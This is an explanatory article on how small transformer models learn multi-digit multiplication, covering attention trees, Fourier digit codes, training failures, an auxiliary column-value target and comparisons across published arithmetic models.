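The contributions add up to 1,965. The 65 is already settled as the last two digits of the answer, and the remaining 19 is the column value of column 2. Its last digit, 9, is c₂.

The table gives the earliest possible positions, but a head can also combine two digits at later ones, including the answer digits the model has already written and the markers between the problem and the answer. Since the first layer has four heads, the state at one position can hold up to four pairs.

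A diagram of the calculation starts at c₂, branches to the positions that hold the pairs, and branches again from each position to two operand digits. Bai and colleagues call this an attention tree and also, more exactly, a directed acyclic graph, which is a network of arrows without loops. In a true tree, each stored pair could serve only one answer digit, but here it can serve several. The pair a₁b₀, for example, belongs to column 1 but can also affect c₂ and higher digits through carries. The higher digits depend on more pairs: 10 for c₃, 13 for c₄, 15 for c₅ and all 16 for c₆ and c₇.

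#### Why the pairs have to come first

Pairing the digits in the first layer solves a problem that a single round of attention can't easily solve. Suppose a head gave equal weight to a₁, a₂, b₀ and b₁ and added their vectors. With a₂ = 8, a₁ = 3, b₀ = 5 and b₁ = 1, the two partial products in column 2 add up to 8 × 5 + 3 × 1 = 43. Swapping a₂ and a₁ changes the total to 3 × 5 + 8 × 1 = 23, but the head would produce the same output, because adding the vectors loses the information about which digits belong together.

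Once the pairs have become products, the rest is mostly addition. By the time the model predicts c₂, it has already written c₀ and c₁, so it can use them to work out the carry. The column value is then exactly

v₂ = s₂ + s₁/10 + s₀/100 − c₁/10 − c₀/100.

In the example, this is 18 + 1.6 + 0.05 − 0.6 − 0.05 = 19. The formula contains no rounding and no step that depends on another, whereas the school method works out the carries one after the other. Attention is good at such weighted sums, so a two-layer model could multiply the pairs in the first layer, form the column value with the second layer's heads and reduce 19 to 9 with the last MLP block.

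This division of labor fits the attention maps and the probe, but Bai and colleagues haven't shown that the model uses this formula. For instance, an attention map can show that a second-layer head attends to the position of c₁, but not whether the head is fetching the digit itself or a pair that the model stored there.

#### What attention maps can hide

Bai and colleagues averaged the attention maps over 1,000 problems. An average map that gives half the weight to a₁ and half to b₁ could come from a head that splits its attention between them in every problem, or from one that attends only to a₁ in half of the problems and only to b₁ in the other half. Only the first head would combine information from the two digits.

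The heads' outputs help rule out the second possibility. A head that attended to one digit at a time would produce about twenty different outputs, one for each digit value in each operand. Bai and colleagues found that each output instead combines a digit from each operand, which gives up to 100 different outputs.

An attention weight shows how much of a position's content a head takes in, but later layers may not use a pair that the head has stored. Attention maps are therefore good evidence of where information can flow, but weaker evidence of which information determines the answer.

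#### The calculation differs from the written steps

The model's training lines contained row products and running totals, such as 41,655 and 124,965, but never individual digit pairs such as 3 × 1 or column sums. Yet the attention maps show the model collecting pairs of digits for each column. So the model seems to reach the same answer as the written steps but organize the calculation differently.

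A worked long multiplication adds one row after another, but two layers are too few to give each step its own layer, which left the model little alternative to working in parallel. Tsilivis and colleagues discuss the same possibility for their counting tasks. A model could spread T steps over about T layers, or it could do much of the work in parallel and get the same result with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of T. Working in parallel doesn't necessarily sacrifice accuracy, because the digit pairs in a long multiplication don't depend on one another and can all be formed at once.

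Huang and colleagues found a cleaner version of the attention tree on the parity task. They trained a four-layer model on lists of 30 numbers, 16 of which mattered. It reached 100 percent accuracy, and at each point in the tree, attention was concentrated on the two numbers that the model had to multiply next. Gradually removing written steps can therefore produce such a structure, although Huang and colleagues built much of it into the model by assigning each level of the tree to one layer and using written steps that already followed the tree. Bai and colleagues' model had no such assignment and had to find the pairs from steps organized by row.

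### A weighted sum of two digits

Bringing two digits together is not the same as multiplying them, because attention only forms a weighted sum. If a first-layer head gives weight α to a digit i of the first operand and the rest to a digit j of the second, its output is

output = αAᵢ + (1 − α)Bⱼ,

where Aᵢ and Bⱼ are the vectors that the head reads from the two digits. For 3 × 5 with equal weights, the output is the point halfway between the vector for 3 and the vector for 5.

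These outputs, taken over all 100 pairs of digits, form a Minkowski sum. *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* (2023) gives the usual definition, in which the Minkowski sum of two sets contains every result of adding a member of one to a member of the other. The Minkowski sum of {0, 1, 2} and {0, 10, 20} has nine members, and each comes from only one pair of numbers. For example, 21 can come only from 1 + 20. The Minkowski sum of {0, 1, 2} with itself has only five members, from 0 to 4, and 2 could come from 0 + 2 or 1 + 1.

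Whether the model can recover the pair therefore depends on the vectors and the weights. If α is close to 1, the outputs form ten clusters, one for each digit of the first operand. Each cluster contains a small copy of the arrangement of the second operand's digits. The model can then find the first digit from the cluster and the second from the position within it.

Any head that divides its attention between two digits in fixed proportions will produce a Minkowski sum, whatever the task, so the University of Chicago article slightly overstates the role of training when it describes the sum as something that emerged naturally. When several heads work together, *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* proves that their combined output always lies in a Minkowski sum of the regions that the separate heads can reach. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025),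 a study of the image model DINO, adds that under suitable conditions the heads can reach every point of that sum. Bai and colleagues' model still had to learn which two digits to attend to, and vectors that keep the different pairs distinct.

#### From a sum to a product

The same article says that the early layers compute the products of digit pairs. The heads alone can't do this, because for fixed weights their output contains only one term for each digit. Something nonlinear has to follow. For ordinary numbers, one way to get from sums to a product is

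xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4.

For 3 × 5, this gives (64 − 4)/4 = 15. The squares are the nonlinear part.

The parity model of Huang and colleagues has an especially simple version of this step. Its inputs are all +1 or −1, and the heads average two of them. Equal inputs average to +1 or −1 and have a product of +1, while different inputs average to 0 and have a product of −1. A fixed function can therefore convert the average into the product.

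Digits need a more complicated function, since a pair can have 37 different products, from 0 to 81. In Bai and colleagues' model, the first MLP block is the natural place to compute it. The block comes directly after the first-layer heads and works on the same position, so it could convert a pair into its product before the second layer collects it. It might also do only part of the conversion and leave the rest to the last MLP block. The published account doesn't establish where this step, the actual multiplication, takes place.

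### Ten digits on a pentagonal prism

Bai and colleagues also found that the model encodes single digits as the corners of a pentagonal prism, a solid with two parallel five-sided faces. One face holds the even digits and the other holds the odd ones. A digit's position around its face depends on its remainder after division by 5.

| Remainder after division by 5 | Even face | Odd face |
|---|---|---|
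| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 |

For a digit n, the coordinates cos(2πn/5) and sin(2πn/5) give its position on a five-sided face, and (−1)ⁿ determines which of the two faces it is on. These are Fourier features with periods 5 and 2. Each edge between the faces joins two digits that differ by 5, such as 2 and 7.

This code is convenient for finding the last digit of a column value. In column 3 of 8331 × 5015, the partial products are 40, 3, 0 and 5, and the incoming carry is 1. Three of these five numbers are odd, so the total is odd. The five numbers leave remainders of 0, 3, 0, 0 and 1 when divided by 5, and these add up to 4. The only odd digit with remainder 4 is 9, so the correct answer digit can be found without computing the full total of 49.

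However, the prism encodes only the last digit, so it omits the 4 that the model has to carry. This is a reason to take the probe for the column value seriously.

The Minkowski sums have the same limitation. If the vectors had only the three coordinates of the prism and a head weighted both digits equally, 6 × 7 and 1 × 2 would give the same output. Each pair has one even and one odd digit, and the remainders after division by 5 are 1 and 2 in both pairs. Their products, 42 and 2, end in the same digit but have different tens. The same is true of 8 × 9 = 72 and 3 × 4 = 12. Of the 55 possible pairs of digits (ignoring order), 20 would share their output with another pair. In each of these cases, the output would still determine the last digit of the product but might not determine the tens.

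The model can avoid this in at least two ways. Unequal weights would separate the pairs, and so would an additional circle of period 10, on which 6 and 7 lie opposite 1 and 2. Bai and colleagues' fits suggest that the model has such a circle.

#### How well the code fits

To measure the fit, Bai and colleagues represented parts of the model as lists of ten numbers, one for each digit. They then tried to reproduce each list as a weighted sum of six functions: a constant, a sine and a cosine of period 10, a sine and a cosine of period 5, and the alternating function (−1)ⁿ.

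| Part of the model | Median R² |
|---|---|
| Input vectors of the digits | 0.84 |
| Output weights of the last MLP block | 0.95 |
| Final internal state | 0.99 |

Six functions have so much freedom to fit a list of only ten entries that even random numbers would give an average R² of about 0.56. Against this baseline, an R² of 0.84 is good but not overwhelming, while 0.99 leaves almost nothing unexplained.

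The three figures are also not independent, because Bai and colleagues got one number per digit from the MLP weights and the final state by comparing them with the input vectors of the ten digits. Any Fourier pattern in the input vectors therefore tends to reappear in the other two rows. The researchers also report a perfect fit after adding sines and cosines for the two remaining frequencies, but this is uninformative because the resulting ten functions can fit any list of ten numbers exactly.

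The fits also do not test the prism by itself, because it uses only three of the six functions. The circle of period 10 may account for part of the result. The figures support a Fourier code for the digits, with the prism as the part of that code that appears as a solid shape.

Arrangements other than a prism also work. In the model of Satariyan and colleagues, which encodes carries as angles on a ring, the digits' input vectors lie on a circle in order of value. That picture shows only two dimensions, so it could miss another direction that encodes parity. But it suggests that models can learn to multiply with digit codes in which different features dominate.

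Models may split 10 into 2 and 5 for a more general reason. Tsilivis and colleagues studied counting tasks where the answer is a remainder, and prime divisors appeared to be the hardest. They suspect that transformers can represent a count more compactly when the divisor splits into small factors, because the model can follow a separate, shorter cycle for each factor. The prism does this for 10, with one cycle of length 2 and one of length 5. No one has tested whether this is why Bai and colleagues' model uses the prism.

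### Steps that still lack a causal test

Changing the input digits is the only causal test of this model's calculation. For the steps between the operands and the answer, Bai and colleagues rely on probes, attention maps and the shape of the internal states. This evidence is consistent, and the model has so few heads that a completely different method seems unlikely, but none of it shows what would happen if a particular component were removed.

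Activation patching could directly test whether the model uses the pairs it stores. In 8331 × 5015, the pair a₁b₁ is 3 × 1. If researchers replaced only the stored version of this pair with one from a problem in which it is 3 × 4, the partial product would rise from 3 to 12 and the value of column 2 from 19 to 28, so c₂ should change from 9 to 8. The carry into column 3 would rise from 1 to 2, which should change c₃ from 9 to 0. If the answer stayed the same, the model would have to be getting the pair from somewhere else.

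The experiment would be hard because one position may hold several pairs. The second problem would need to match the first in every other pair at that position, or the researchers would have to find the part of the state that represents a₁b₁. Switching off one head at a time would be simpler. The attention tree predicts which pairs each head handles, and therefore which answer digits should be wrong when that head is off.

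Satariyan and colleagues did test carries by patching, but their model has six layers, writes the highest digit first and puts spaces between the digits. Their results make it more plausible that small transformers can learn to use carries internally, but they don't confirm the attention tree in Bai and colleagues' model.

The analysis also lacks independent confirmation. Bai and colleagues have published their code, and other researchers have discussed the findings, including Satariyan and colleagues and Wei (2026) in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, but neither paper repeats the analysis of the original model. Repeating the training and analysis with several random seeds would be especially useful, because the seed can determine whether this kind of training succeeds, and two successful runs could arrive at different mechanisms. Bai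 and colleagues' second successful model, which they trained to predict column values, forms a similar tree in its first layer but also has a second-layer head that attends to all the digits a column needs at once.

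## The same small model under ordinary training, and with one added target

Bai and colleagues also trained their two-layer model in the ordinary way, on operands and answers only, without the written steps. They kept the same architecture, 80,800 problems, reversed digits and learning rate. This version got about 1 percent of products right. Its accuracy levelled off after 13 epochs, the number the successful model needed, and was still the same after 60.

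A larger model did no better. With 12 layers and eight attention heads per layer, accuracy again stopped at about 1 percent.

### Few right answers, many right digits

The failing two-layer model got about 81 percent of the individual answer digits right (80 percent in the 12-layer version) but only 1 percent of whole answers, because one wrong digit makes the whole product wrong. On average, an answer had about one and a half wrong digits out of eight.

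The errors must cluster in a few columns. If each digit independently had an 81 percent chance of being right, about 19 percent of the answers would be completely correct. A model that always got six digits right and guessed the other two at random would get 77.5 percent of the digits and 1 percent of the answers right, which is close to the real figures.

### Which digits the model learns

For each answer digit, training calculates a loss of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct digit. The loss is 2.30 if the model spreads its probability evenly over all ten digits, and 0.01 if it gives the correct digit 99 percent. The gradient of the loss shows how to adjust each parameter to reduce the loss. Bai and colleagues tracked the loss and the size of the gradient separately for each digit.

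The model first learned the two lowest digits, c₀ and c₁, and the highest, c₇. It learned c₂ later and never learned c₃ to c₆. A digit's gradient approaches zero as its loss does, so once the model had learned c₂, the gradient came almost entirely from the four middle digits, yet their losses stopped falling. The 12-layer model followed the same pattern.

The model did better than guessing on at least some of the four digits it "never learned". Its overall accuracy was 81 percent, so if the other four digits were always right, c₃ to c₆ were right about 62 percent of the time on average. The easiest of them is probably c₆. The model predicts c₆ after the six lower digits, so an estimate of the product to within a percent or two is usually enough to choose it.

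The same reasoning explains why c₇ comes so early. The last seven digits of 8331 × 5015 are 1,779,965, so the product can only be 1,779,965, 11,779,965, 21,779,965 and so on. The crude estimate 8000 × 5000 = 40,000,000 is enough to identify 41,779,965 as the answer.

Models that succeed at multiplication can also learn the answer's digits from both ends. The models in *Shattered Compositionality* that multiplied a long number by a single digit did this, and the order in which they learned them followed a measure of how much information the inputs give about each digit once the carries are known.

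### What the failing model lacks

Bai and colleagues ran the same two tests on the failing model as on the successful one. When they replaced single operand digits, some expected shifts in the answer scores did not appear. For example, a model whose scores for c₄ don't change with the units digit of the second operand can't get both 8331 × 5015 and 8331 × 5016 right.

The second test, a linear probe for the column value, failed on this model, according to the UChicago Data Science Institute. A probe could roughly estimate the column value from the separate digits alone, so a complete failure would suggest that some digits never reach the position where the model needs them.

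Wrong middle digits could also come from a model that collects all the right digits and combines them incorrectly. The two tests together make this less likely. But they describe the model at the end of training, so they don't explain why it failed to collect the digits.

### How training can get stuck

Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to a local optimum, a setting of the parameters that no small adjustment can improve, although a very different setting would be much better. The failing model's setting works for the outer digits but lacks the connections to distant digits that the middle ones require.

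Training can stall even when each problem still produces large gradients for the middle digits, because these gradients can cancel out across many problems. Suppose that two problems lead to the same internal state just before c₄, but the correct digit is 3 in one and 7 in the other. The first problem's gradient raises the score of 3 and lowers that of 7, and the second does the opposite.

To improve further, the model has to give the two problems different states, which requires using more of the operands' digits. But Dziri and colleagues' figures show that one or two more digits provide almost no information about the middle of the product, so a small step towards the right solution barely improves the model's predictions.

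The loss curves don't prove that this is a strict local optimum, because a loss that was still falling extremely slowly could look just as flat for 60 epochs. Researchers could test this by training for far longer, or by checking whether any small change to the final parameters still lowers the loss. The experiments stopped at 60 epochs and 12 layers, so they don't establish the UChicago article's claim that the model can't escape however long it trains or however large it gets.

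### Adding the column value as a target

If the model fails because it never assembles the column value, training it to do so should help. Bai and colleagues attached a linear readout to two of the four attention heads in the second layer. At the position where the model predicts cₖ, the readout on head h turns the head's output oₕₖ into a single number:

zₕₖ = wₕ · oₕₖ

Here wₕ is a list of weights that the model learns along with everything else. The extra loss is the average squared difference between these numbers and the true column values vₖ, over both heads and all eight answer positions:

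L_extra = ½ Σₕ ⅛ Σₖ (zₕₖ − vₖ)²

Training then minimizes the total

L = L_answer + λ L_extra,

where L_answer is the ordinary loss for the answer and λ sets the weight of the extra one.

In column 3 of 8331 × 5015, the target is 49. If one readout gives 45 instead, the squared error is 16. This error is divided by 16 (two heads times eight positions), so it adds 1 to L_extra.

The readout has the same form as a linear probe, but researchers normally fit a probe to a finished model without changing the model. Here, the readout's errors also change the model, so training favors internal states that make the column value easy to read. The model never outputs the column values, and it works without the readouts after training.

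With this addition, the two-layer model got 99 percent of products right. It first learned c₀, c₁ and c₇, as the failing model had, but then worked inwards through c₂, c₃, c₄ and c₆, and learned c₅ last.

c₅ comes last even though column 5 has only two partial products of its own, while column 3 has four. It may be hardest because the carry into column 5 depends on nearly all the other partial products and c₅ is not easy to approximate. Column 6 depends on even more partial products, but a good estimate of the product's size is much more useful for c₆ than for c₅.

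The first layer forms an attention tree, as in the model trained with implicit chain of thought. Unlike that model, this one has a second-layer head that, at answer position k, attends to all the operand digits from place 0 to place k.

The new target may have produced this extra head. A weighted sum of the separate digits gives a rough column value, and a head that attends to all of them is well suited to computing it. The stored pairs could then supply the correction. Bai and colleagues compared only the two models' attention maps, so this explanation is a guess, and so is any closer match between the models' methods.

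### Partial credit

The column value has an advantage as a target that has little to do with distance in the text. A model gets credit for coming close to a column value, but almost none for coming close to an answer digit. Take column 3, which has four partial products, and suppose that the digits are random and there is no carry. A model that has worked out some of the products and makes the best possible guess about the rest would do as follows:

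| Partial products worked out | Typical error in the column sum | Chance of the right last digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 40 | 11% |
| 1 of 4 | 35 | 12% |
| 2 of 4 | 28 | 14.5% |
| 3 of 4 | 20 | 27% |
| 4 of 4 | 0 | 100% |

When the answer digit is the only target, the first two partial products reduce the error by almost nothing, and most of the reduction comes with the fourth. Adding the column sum as a target makes each product reduce the error noticeably. Even a single operand digit then helps, because each of the eight digits in this column accounts for about 10 percent of the variation in its sum.

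The squared error also puts most weight on the columns where ordinary training fails. A readout that always predicted the average column sum would have a mean squared error of about 400 in column 0 and about 1,600 in column 3.

### What the repair does and doesn't establish

The 99 percent result shows that a model with two layers of four heads each can multiply four-digit numbers almost perfectly, and that adding this target is enough for it to learn to do so. The result also contradicts the UChicago article's statement that the failing model lacks an architecture for storing and retrieving intermediate results. Both models have the same architecture, and the readouts only affect training.

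The improvement from the added target is weaker evidence about the cause of the failure, because the target reveals much of the calculation. Each column value is the answer digit plus ten times the next carry (49 is 9 plus 4 × 10). The model already has the answer digits as targets, so the new target adds every carry in every training problem. A model that improves after being given all the carries may have been missing several things.

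The target changes at least two things at once. It requires information from distant digits, and it rewards partial progress. Two variations could help to separate these effects:

- **A target that only requires the digits.** The readouts could predict the plain sum of all the operand digits that column k depends on. The model would have to collect the digits, but it would get no help with multiplying them or with the carries.
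- **A target without partial credit.** The readouts could choose the exact column value from a list of possible values, with 48 counting as no better than 5 when the answer is 49. This would supply the same information as the original target but give no reward for being close.

If the model succeeded under the first variation, that would suggest that missing connections are the main problem. If it failed under the second, the shape of the reward would seem more important.

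The early success with c₇ suggests that distance isn't the only difficulty. Formally, c₇ depends on all sixteen digit pairs and c₃ on only ten, yet the failing model learned c₇ among the first digits and never learned c₃. A digit that depends on many distant positions can be easy to learn if there is a good approximation for it.

Other changes have also made ordinary training work. Satariyan and colleagues put spaces between the digits and reached 89 percent without a target for any carry. Wei questions the diagnosis, arguing that the long-range dependency comes from writing the problem as a single row of symbols, not from multiplication.

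Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their fix is specific to multiplication. They present it as an example of an inductive bias, a feature of the model or its training that favors some solutions over others. They hope researchers will find more general inductive biases. For most tasks, nobody has a formula for the intermediate quantity a model should compute.

### Was the training set too small?

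The 80,800 problems are a tenth of the number that Deng and colleagues used for the same task. The failing model got only about 1 percent of its own training problems right, so it wasn't memorizing its examples and failing on new ones, a common problem with small training sets. The two successful models learned the rule from the same problems, so the problems contain enough information for a model that gets some extra guidance.

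A larger set could still help in a different way, because more varied problems make memorized details less useful and weak but consistent signals easier to tell from noise. The best test would be to train the same two-layer model on many more problems and change nothing else. Bai and colleagues don't report this experiment, but models from other studies give some indication of the result. None of the models in this table had written steps for the multiplication itself or a target for the column value.

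| Model | Layers | Training examples | Four-digit products right | Five-digit products right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues' small model | 2 | 80,800 | about 1% | – |
| Bai and colleagues' larger model | 12 | 80,800 | about 1% | – |
| Satariyan and colleagues' model, no spaces | 6 | 1 million | 1% | – |
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 808,000 | 29% | 1% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 808,000 | 76% | 2% |
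| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 808,000 | 34% | 1% |
| MathGLM-10M | 15 | 50 million, mixed arithmetic | 79.7% | 41.6% |
| MathGLM-100M | 35 | 50 million, mixed arithmetic | 80.4% | 55.6% |
| MathGLM-500M | 40 | 50 million, mixed arithmetic | 90.0% | 59.6% |
| MathGLM-2B | 40 | 50 million, mixed arithmetic | 94.9% | 89.9% |

The GPT-2 figures come from the 2023 study by Deng and colleagues, who fine-tuned pretrained models on reversed digits. GPT-2 Medium got every digit right, including the middle ones, in 76 percent of the products. So ordinary training doesn't always end in the solution that Bai and colleagues found. But these models differ from theirs in pretraining, size and amount of data, and any of these could explain the different result.

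More layers didn't reliably help. GPT-2 Large has 12 more layers than GPT-2 Medium but got less than half as many four-digit products right. All three GPT-2 models failed at five digits with the same number of examples.

More examples alone didn't always help either. In Satariyan and colleagues' model without spaces, the middle digits had not improved after 200,000 training steps, or about 26 passes through the data. But they trained this version only once, and it wrote the highest digit first, which makes the task harder.

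### The MathGLM models

The strongest evidence that ordinary training can go much further comes from Yang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator*. They trained four sizes of the MathGLM model from scratch on 50 million arithmetic records, with one token per digit. The main training set had numbers of up to five digits, and they later added 50,000 records with numbers of 5 to 12 digits.

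Most records contain several operations, and the model rewrites the expression after each one. In one training example, the product 3673 × 7531 becomes 27661363 in a single step, without row products or carries. The steps therefore separate the operations, but the model still answers each multiplication directly. The steps help a great deal with long expressions. Without them, the largest model's accuracy on mixed arithmetic fell from 93.0 to 40.8 percent.

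The smallest MathGLM is the most useful one to compare with GPT-2. It has 10 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as GPT-2 Small, and only three more layers. Yet it got 79.7 percent of four-digit products right, compared with 29 percent for GPT-2 Small. MathGLM was trained on about 60 times as many records, most of them with more than one operation, so the amount and variety of training data probably made a large difference. The mixture of easy and hard problems may have helped too.

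Model size mattered more for longer numbers. The largest model, with 2 billion parameters, got more than twice as many five-digit products right as the smallest. Yang and colleagues also found that larger models gained more from additional data, although they measured this on mixed arithmetic rather than multiplication alone.

Even the largest model got about 5 percent of four-digit products and 10 percent of five-digit products wrong, although the abstract describes its accuracy on arithmetic as almost 100 percent. On a separate test of 100 whole-number products, it got 84 right.

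In one published error, MathGLM gave 3626 × 8919 as 32,330,294 instead of 32,340,294, so c₄ is 3 where it should be 4. Column 4 has a sum of 73 and receives a carry of 11. The carry potential is 11.03, so a slight underestimate would give a carry of 10 and this wrong digit. Errors also occurred outside the middle digits. In another example, with an eight-digit and a four-digit number, the second digit of the product was one too high.

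In *Math is hard*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus takes these results as evidence that language models never form a complete and reliable representation of multiplication, however much data they get. He points out that the largest model's accuracy falls from 85 percent with five-digit numbers to 41 percent with twelve-digit ones, while a calculator would stay at 100 percent. These figures come from a test that mixes multiplication with other operations. The longer numbers were also rare in training, with one record for every thousand in the main set.

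The decline shows that the model had not learned a procedure that works for numbers of every length, but not how it multiplies numbers of the lengths it was trained on most. Marcus's broader claim is too strong for numbers of a fixed length, since Bai and colleagues' two successful models got 99 and 100 percent of four-digit products right.

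## Reversed answers, more layers and staged training data

The model that failed in Bai and colleagues' work wrote its answers in reverse, and a 12-layer version did no better. Yet other small transformers have learned to multiply even longer numbers from operands and answers alone. These models also used reversed answers and several layers, and their training data included plenty of easy products.

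### Three changes that work together

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) first studied multiplication by a single digit in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*. They then trained a single-layer transformer to multiply two five-digit numbers, using 2,000 rounds of 64 examples each. Every digit was random, so a number could start with zeros. The model's accuracy on a million new products was 0.0 percent.

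To find the difficulty, the researchers restricted the second operand. When only its last digit could be nonzero, as in 00007, a one-layer model got 85.3 percent of products right in the usual order and 99.3 percent with reversed answers. An operand such as 70003 gives two row products that overlap only in columns 4 and 5. With reversed answers, the model got at least 96 percent of the digits right in every other column, but only 34 percent in column 4 and 43 percent in column 5. One layer was enough to form either row but not to add them reliably. When all five digits could vary, the model reliably predicted only the digits at the ends of the answer, and its accuracy on most middle digits was at chance, as in the fine-tuned Gemma and Llama models.

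The researchers then tried reversing the answers, adding layers and including more easy examples, in which the second operand has at most one nonzero digit (such as 00700). Only 46 of the 100,000 possible operands meet this condition, so 128,000 random examples would include only about 59 easy ones.

| Changes to the one-layer model | Five-digit products right |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| Reversed answers | 0.0% |
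| More easy examples | 0.0% |
| More layers | 1.6% |
| More layers, reversed answers | 8.7% |
| More layers, more easy examples | 64.9% |
| All three | 99.9% |

None of the changes helped much by itself. Once the model had more layers, adding easy examples helped far more than reversing the answers. The 8.7 percent result without easy examples is also consistent with the failure of Bai and colleagues' 12-layer model. Too many easy examples also hurt performance, because the model then trained too little on hard ones.

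A second comparison varied the number of layers:

| Layers | Usual order | Reversed answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 33.6% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 97.4% |
| 8 | 64.9% | 99.6% |
| 12 | 79.1% | 99.9% |

These models were probably all trained on the easy examples, since a deep model with reversed answers scored only 8.7 percent without them. A four-layer model with reversed answers did better than a 12-layer model with answers in the usual order.

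The first table seems to mix models of different depths, since its 64.9 percent matches the eight-layer result in the second table and its 99.9 percent matches the 12-layer result. At 12 layers, reversing the answers would add about 21 points instead of 35.

The deep models needed surprisingly little training. If they also trained for 2,000 rounds, they used 128,000 examples, while GPT-2 Small got only 1 percent of five-digit products right after training on 808,000. It would be useful for other researchers to replicate the result.

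### How many easy products are enough

An earlier study achieved similar results with much longer numbers. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 Small from scratch on 300,000 problems with no written steps. They chose the length of each operand at random, from one digit up to a maximum, so short numbers were common.

With a maximum of five digits, the model got 1 percent of five-digit products right. Reversing the answers raised this only to 2 percent. Padding all numbers to the same length with leading zeros, so that 7 became 00007, raised it to 59 percent, and doing both raised it to 100 percent. Padding puts each decimal place at a fixed position in the text, so the model can apply what it learns from short numbers directly to long ones. Qiu and colleagues' easy examples have the same property.

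With both changes and a maximum of 15 digits, the model correctly computed 100 percent of 12-digit products and 84 percent of 15-digit products. These figures come from 100 test problems for each combination of lengths.

Shen and colleagues also varied how often one-digit operands appeared, with a maximum of ten digits and everything else unchanged. The shares in this table follow from the probabilities they used.

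| Problems with a one-digit operand | Five-digit products right | Ten-digit products right |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 100% | 94% |
| 8% | 100% | 97% |
| 4% | 97% | 0% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the share of easy problems was halved from 8 to 4 percent, accuracy on ten-digit products fell from near-perfect to zero, though 4 percent was still about 13,000 problems. A model trained without any one-digit operands got only 63 percent of two-digit products right. All models trained for 300 passes through the data, so those with fewer easy problems may only have needed more training.

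Another experiment tested whether the training data has to show how easy and hard problems are connected. The researchers reversed the answers but did not pad the numbers. When they replaced the second operand with its last digit in a third of the training problems, accuracy on five-digit products rose from 2 to 17 percent. They then kept both operands in full but used a new symbol, %, meaning that the first operand is multiplied by only the last digit of the second. For example, 65125 % 15306 is 65125 × 6 = 390,750, the first row product of 65125 × 15306. Training with these problems raised accuracy on ordinary five-digit products to 98 percent.

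So practice with row products can help a lot if the model sees them as part of the full problem. In the experiment with fine-tuned Gemma and Llama models, practice with row products alone had slightly lowered accuracy on full products. Even with the new symbol, though, accuracy on six-digit products stayed at zero.

A model can write out easy steps and still get the product wrong. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer model of about 10.6 million parameters that was trained in stages. The model split 983 × 43 into products such as 900 × 40 and usually got these right, but then had to add as many as nine numbers in one line. It gave 43,992 instead of 42,269, and its accuracy on multi-digit products was 0.0 percent.

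The paper concludes that six layers are too few for such a sum. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qiu and colleagues' four-layer model got 97.4 percent of five-digit products right when answering directly, each of which combines 25 partial products. Writing the highest digit of the sum first probably made the task harder.

### What reversal adds

In *Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation*, Sato, Kawamoto and Kera (2025) searched for the best order in which to write an answer, without assuming that it was the reversed one. They briefly trained small models on answers written in many different orders, then kept the orders for which the loss fell fastest. For products of numbers with up to five digits, the search found the fully reversed order among 3.6 million possibilities.

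They then trained a 12-layer model on a million padded problems of mixed lengths and tested it on the longer ones. For numbers with up to five digits, it got 100 percent right with reversed answers and 72.9 percent in the usual order. For numbers with up to ten digits, it got 98.2 percent right with reversed answers and 9.7 percent in the usual order. Reversal therefore matters more for longer numbers. Beyond ten digits, the search failed because even the reversed order was too hard to learn.

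### The subtasks of a one-digit multiplication

In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined what a one-layer model learns when it multiplies a five-digit number by a single digit. They divided the work into multiplying two digits, making a carry and using a carry. The hardest columns are those that both use a carry and make one.

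In 47134 × 9 = 424,206, which the 2024 paper gives as a typical hard case, most columns are of this kind:

| Column | Digit product | Incoming carry | Column value | Answer digit | Next carry | What the column requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4×9 = 36 | 0 | 36 | 6 | 3 | Multiply, make a carry |
| 1 | 3×9 = 27 | 3 | 30 | 0 | 3 | Use a carry, pass one on |
| 2 | 1×9 = 9 | 3 | 12 | 2 | 1 | Use a carry, pass one on |
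| 3 | 7×9 = 63 | 1 | 64 | 4 | 6 | Use a carry, pass one on |
| 4 | 4×9 = 36 | 6 | 42 | 2 | 4 | Use a carry, pass one on |
| 5 | none | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | Use a carry |

Multiplying by 2 is easier. In 47,134 × 2 = 94,268, only column 3 (the digit 7) produces a carry, and column 4 adds it without producing another.

The researchers grouped the training examples by the operations they required and tracked the loss for each group. The loss fell first for plain digit products, then for digits that use a carry, and last, with a lot of noise, for digits that also pass a carry to the next position. The loss for using carries stayed flat until the model could multiply digits. The 2024 paper adds that the model learned products without a carry before those with one.

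Qiu and colleagues compare this to human learners, who also master simple tasks before complex ones. However, the curves show only which digits are hard. A digit that needs no carry is easier for almost any method, so a model with no separate routine for carries could learn the digits in the same order.

#### Removing single attention heads

The attention heads provide better evidence for separate routines. In a three-head model trained with reversed answers, the researchers replaced the output of one head at a time with its average and measured the loss on examples of each subtask.

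| Head removed | Loss: digit products | Loss: making a carry | Loss: using a carry and passing one on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Head 0 | 0.315 | 7.846 | 0.784 |
| Head 1 | 0.632 | 0.979 | 6.161 |
| Head 2 | 5.552 | 1.258 | 1.116 |

Each head matters most for one subtask but also affects others. The paper calls all the smaller effects minor, but a loss of 1.258 means the model typically gave the correct digit a probability of 28 percent, down from nearly 100 percent. The largest losses are well above 2.30, the loss from guessing evenly among ten digits, so in those cases removing the head made the model confident in wrong digits.

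The researchers chose three heads because their roles were easiest to see with that number. With fewer heads, one head handles several subtasks, and with more, some heads do the same subtask. Models with other random seeds, and models for 10- and 15-digit numbers, had similar attention patterns.

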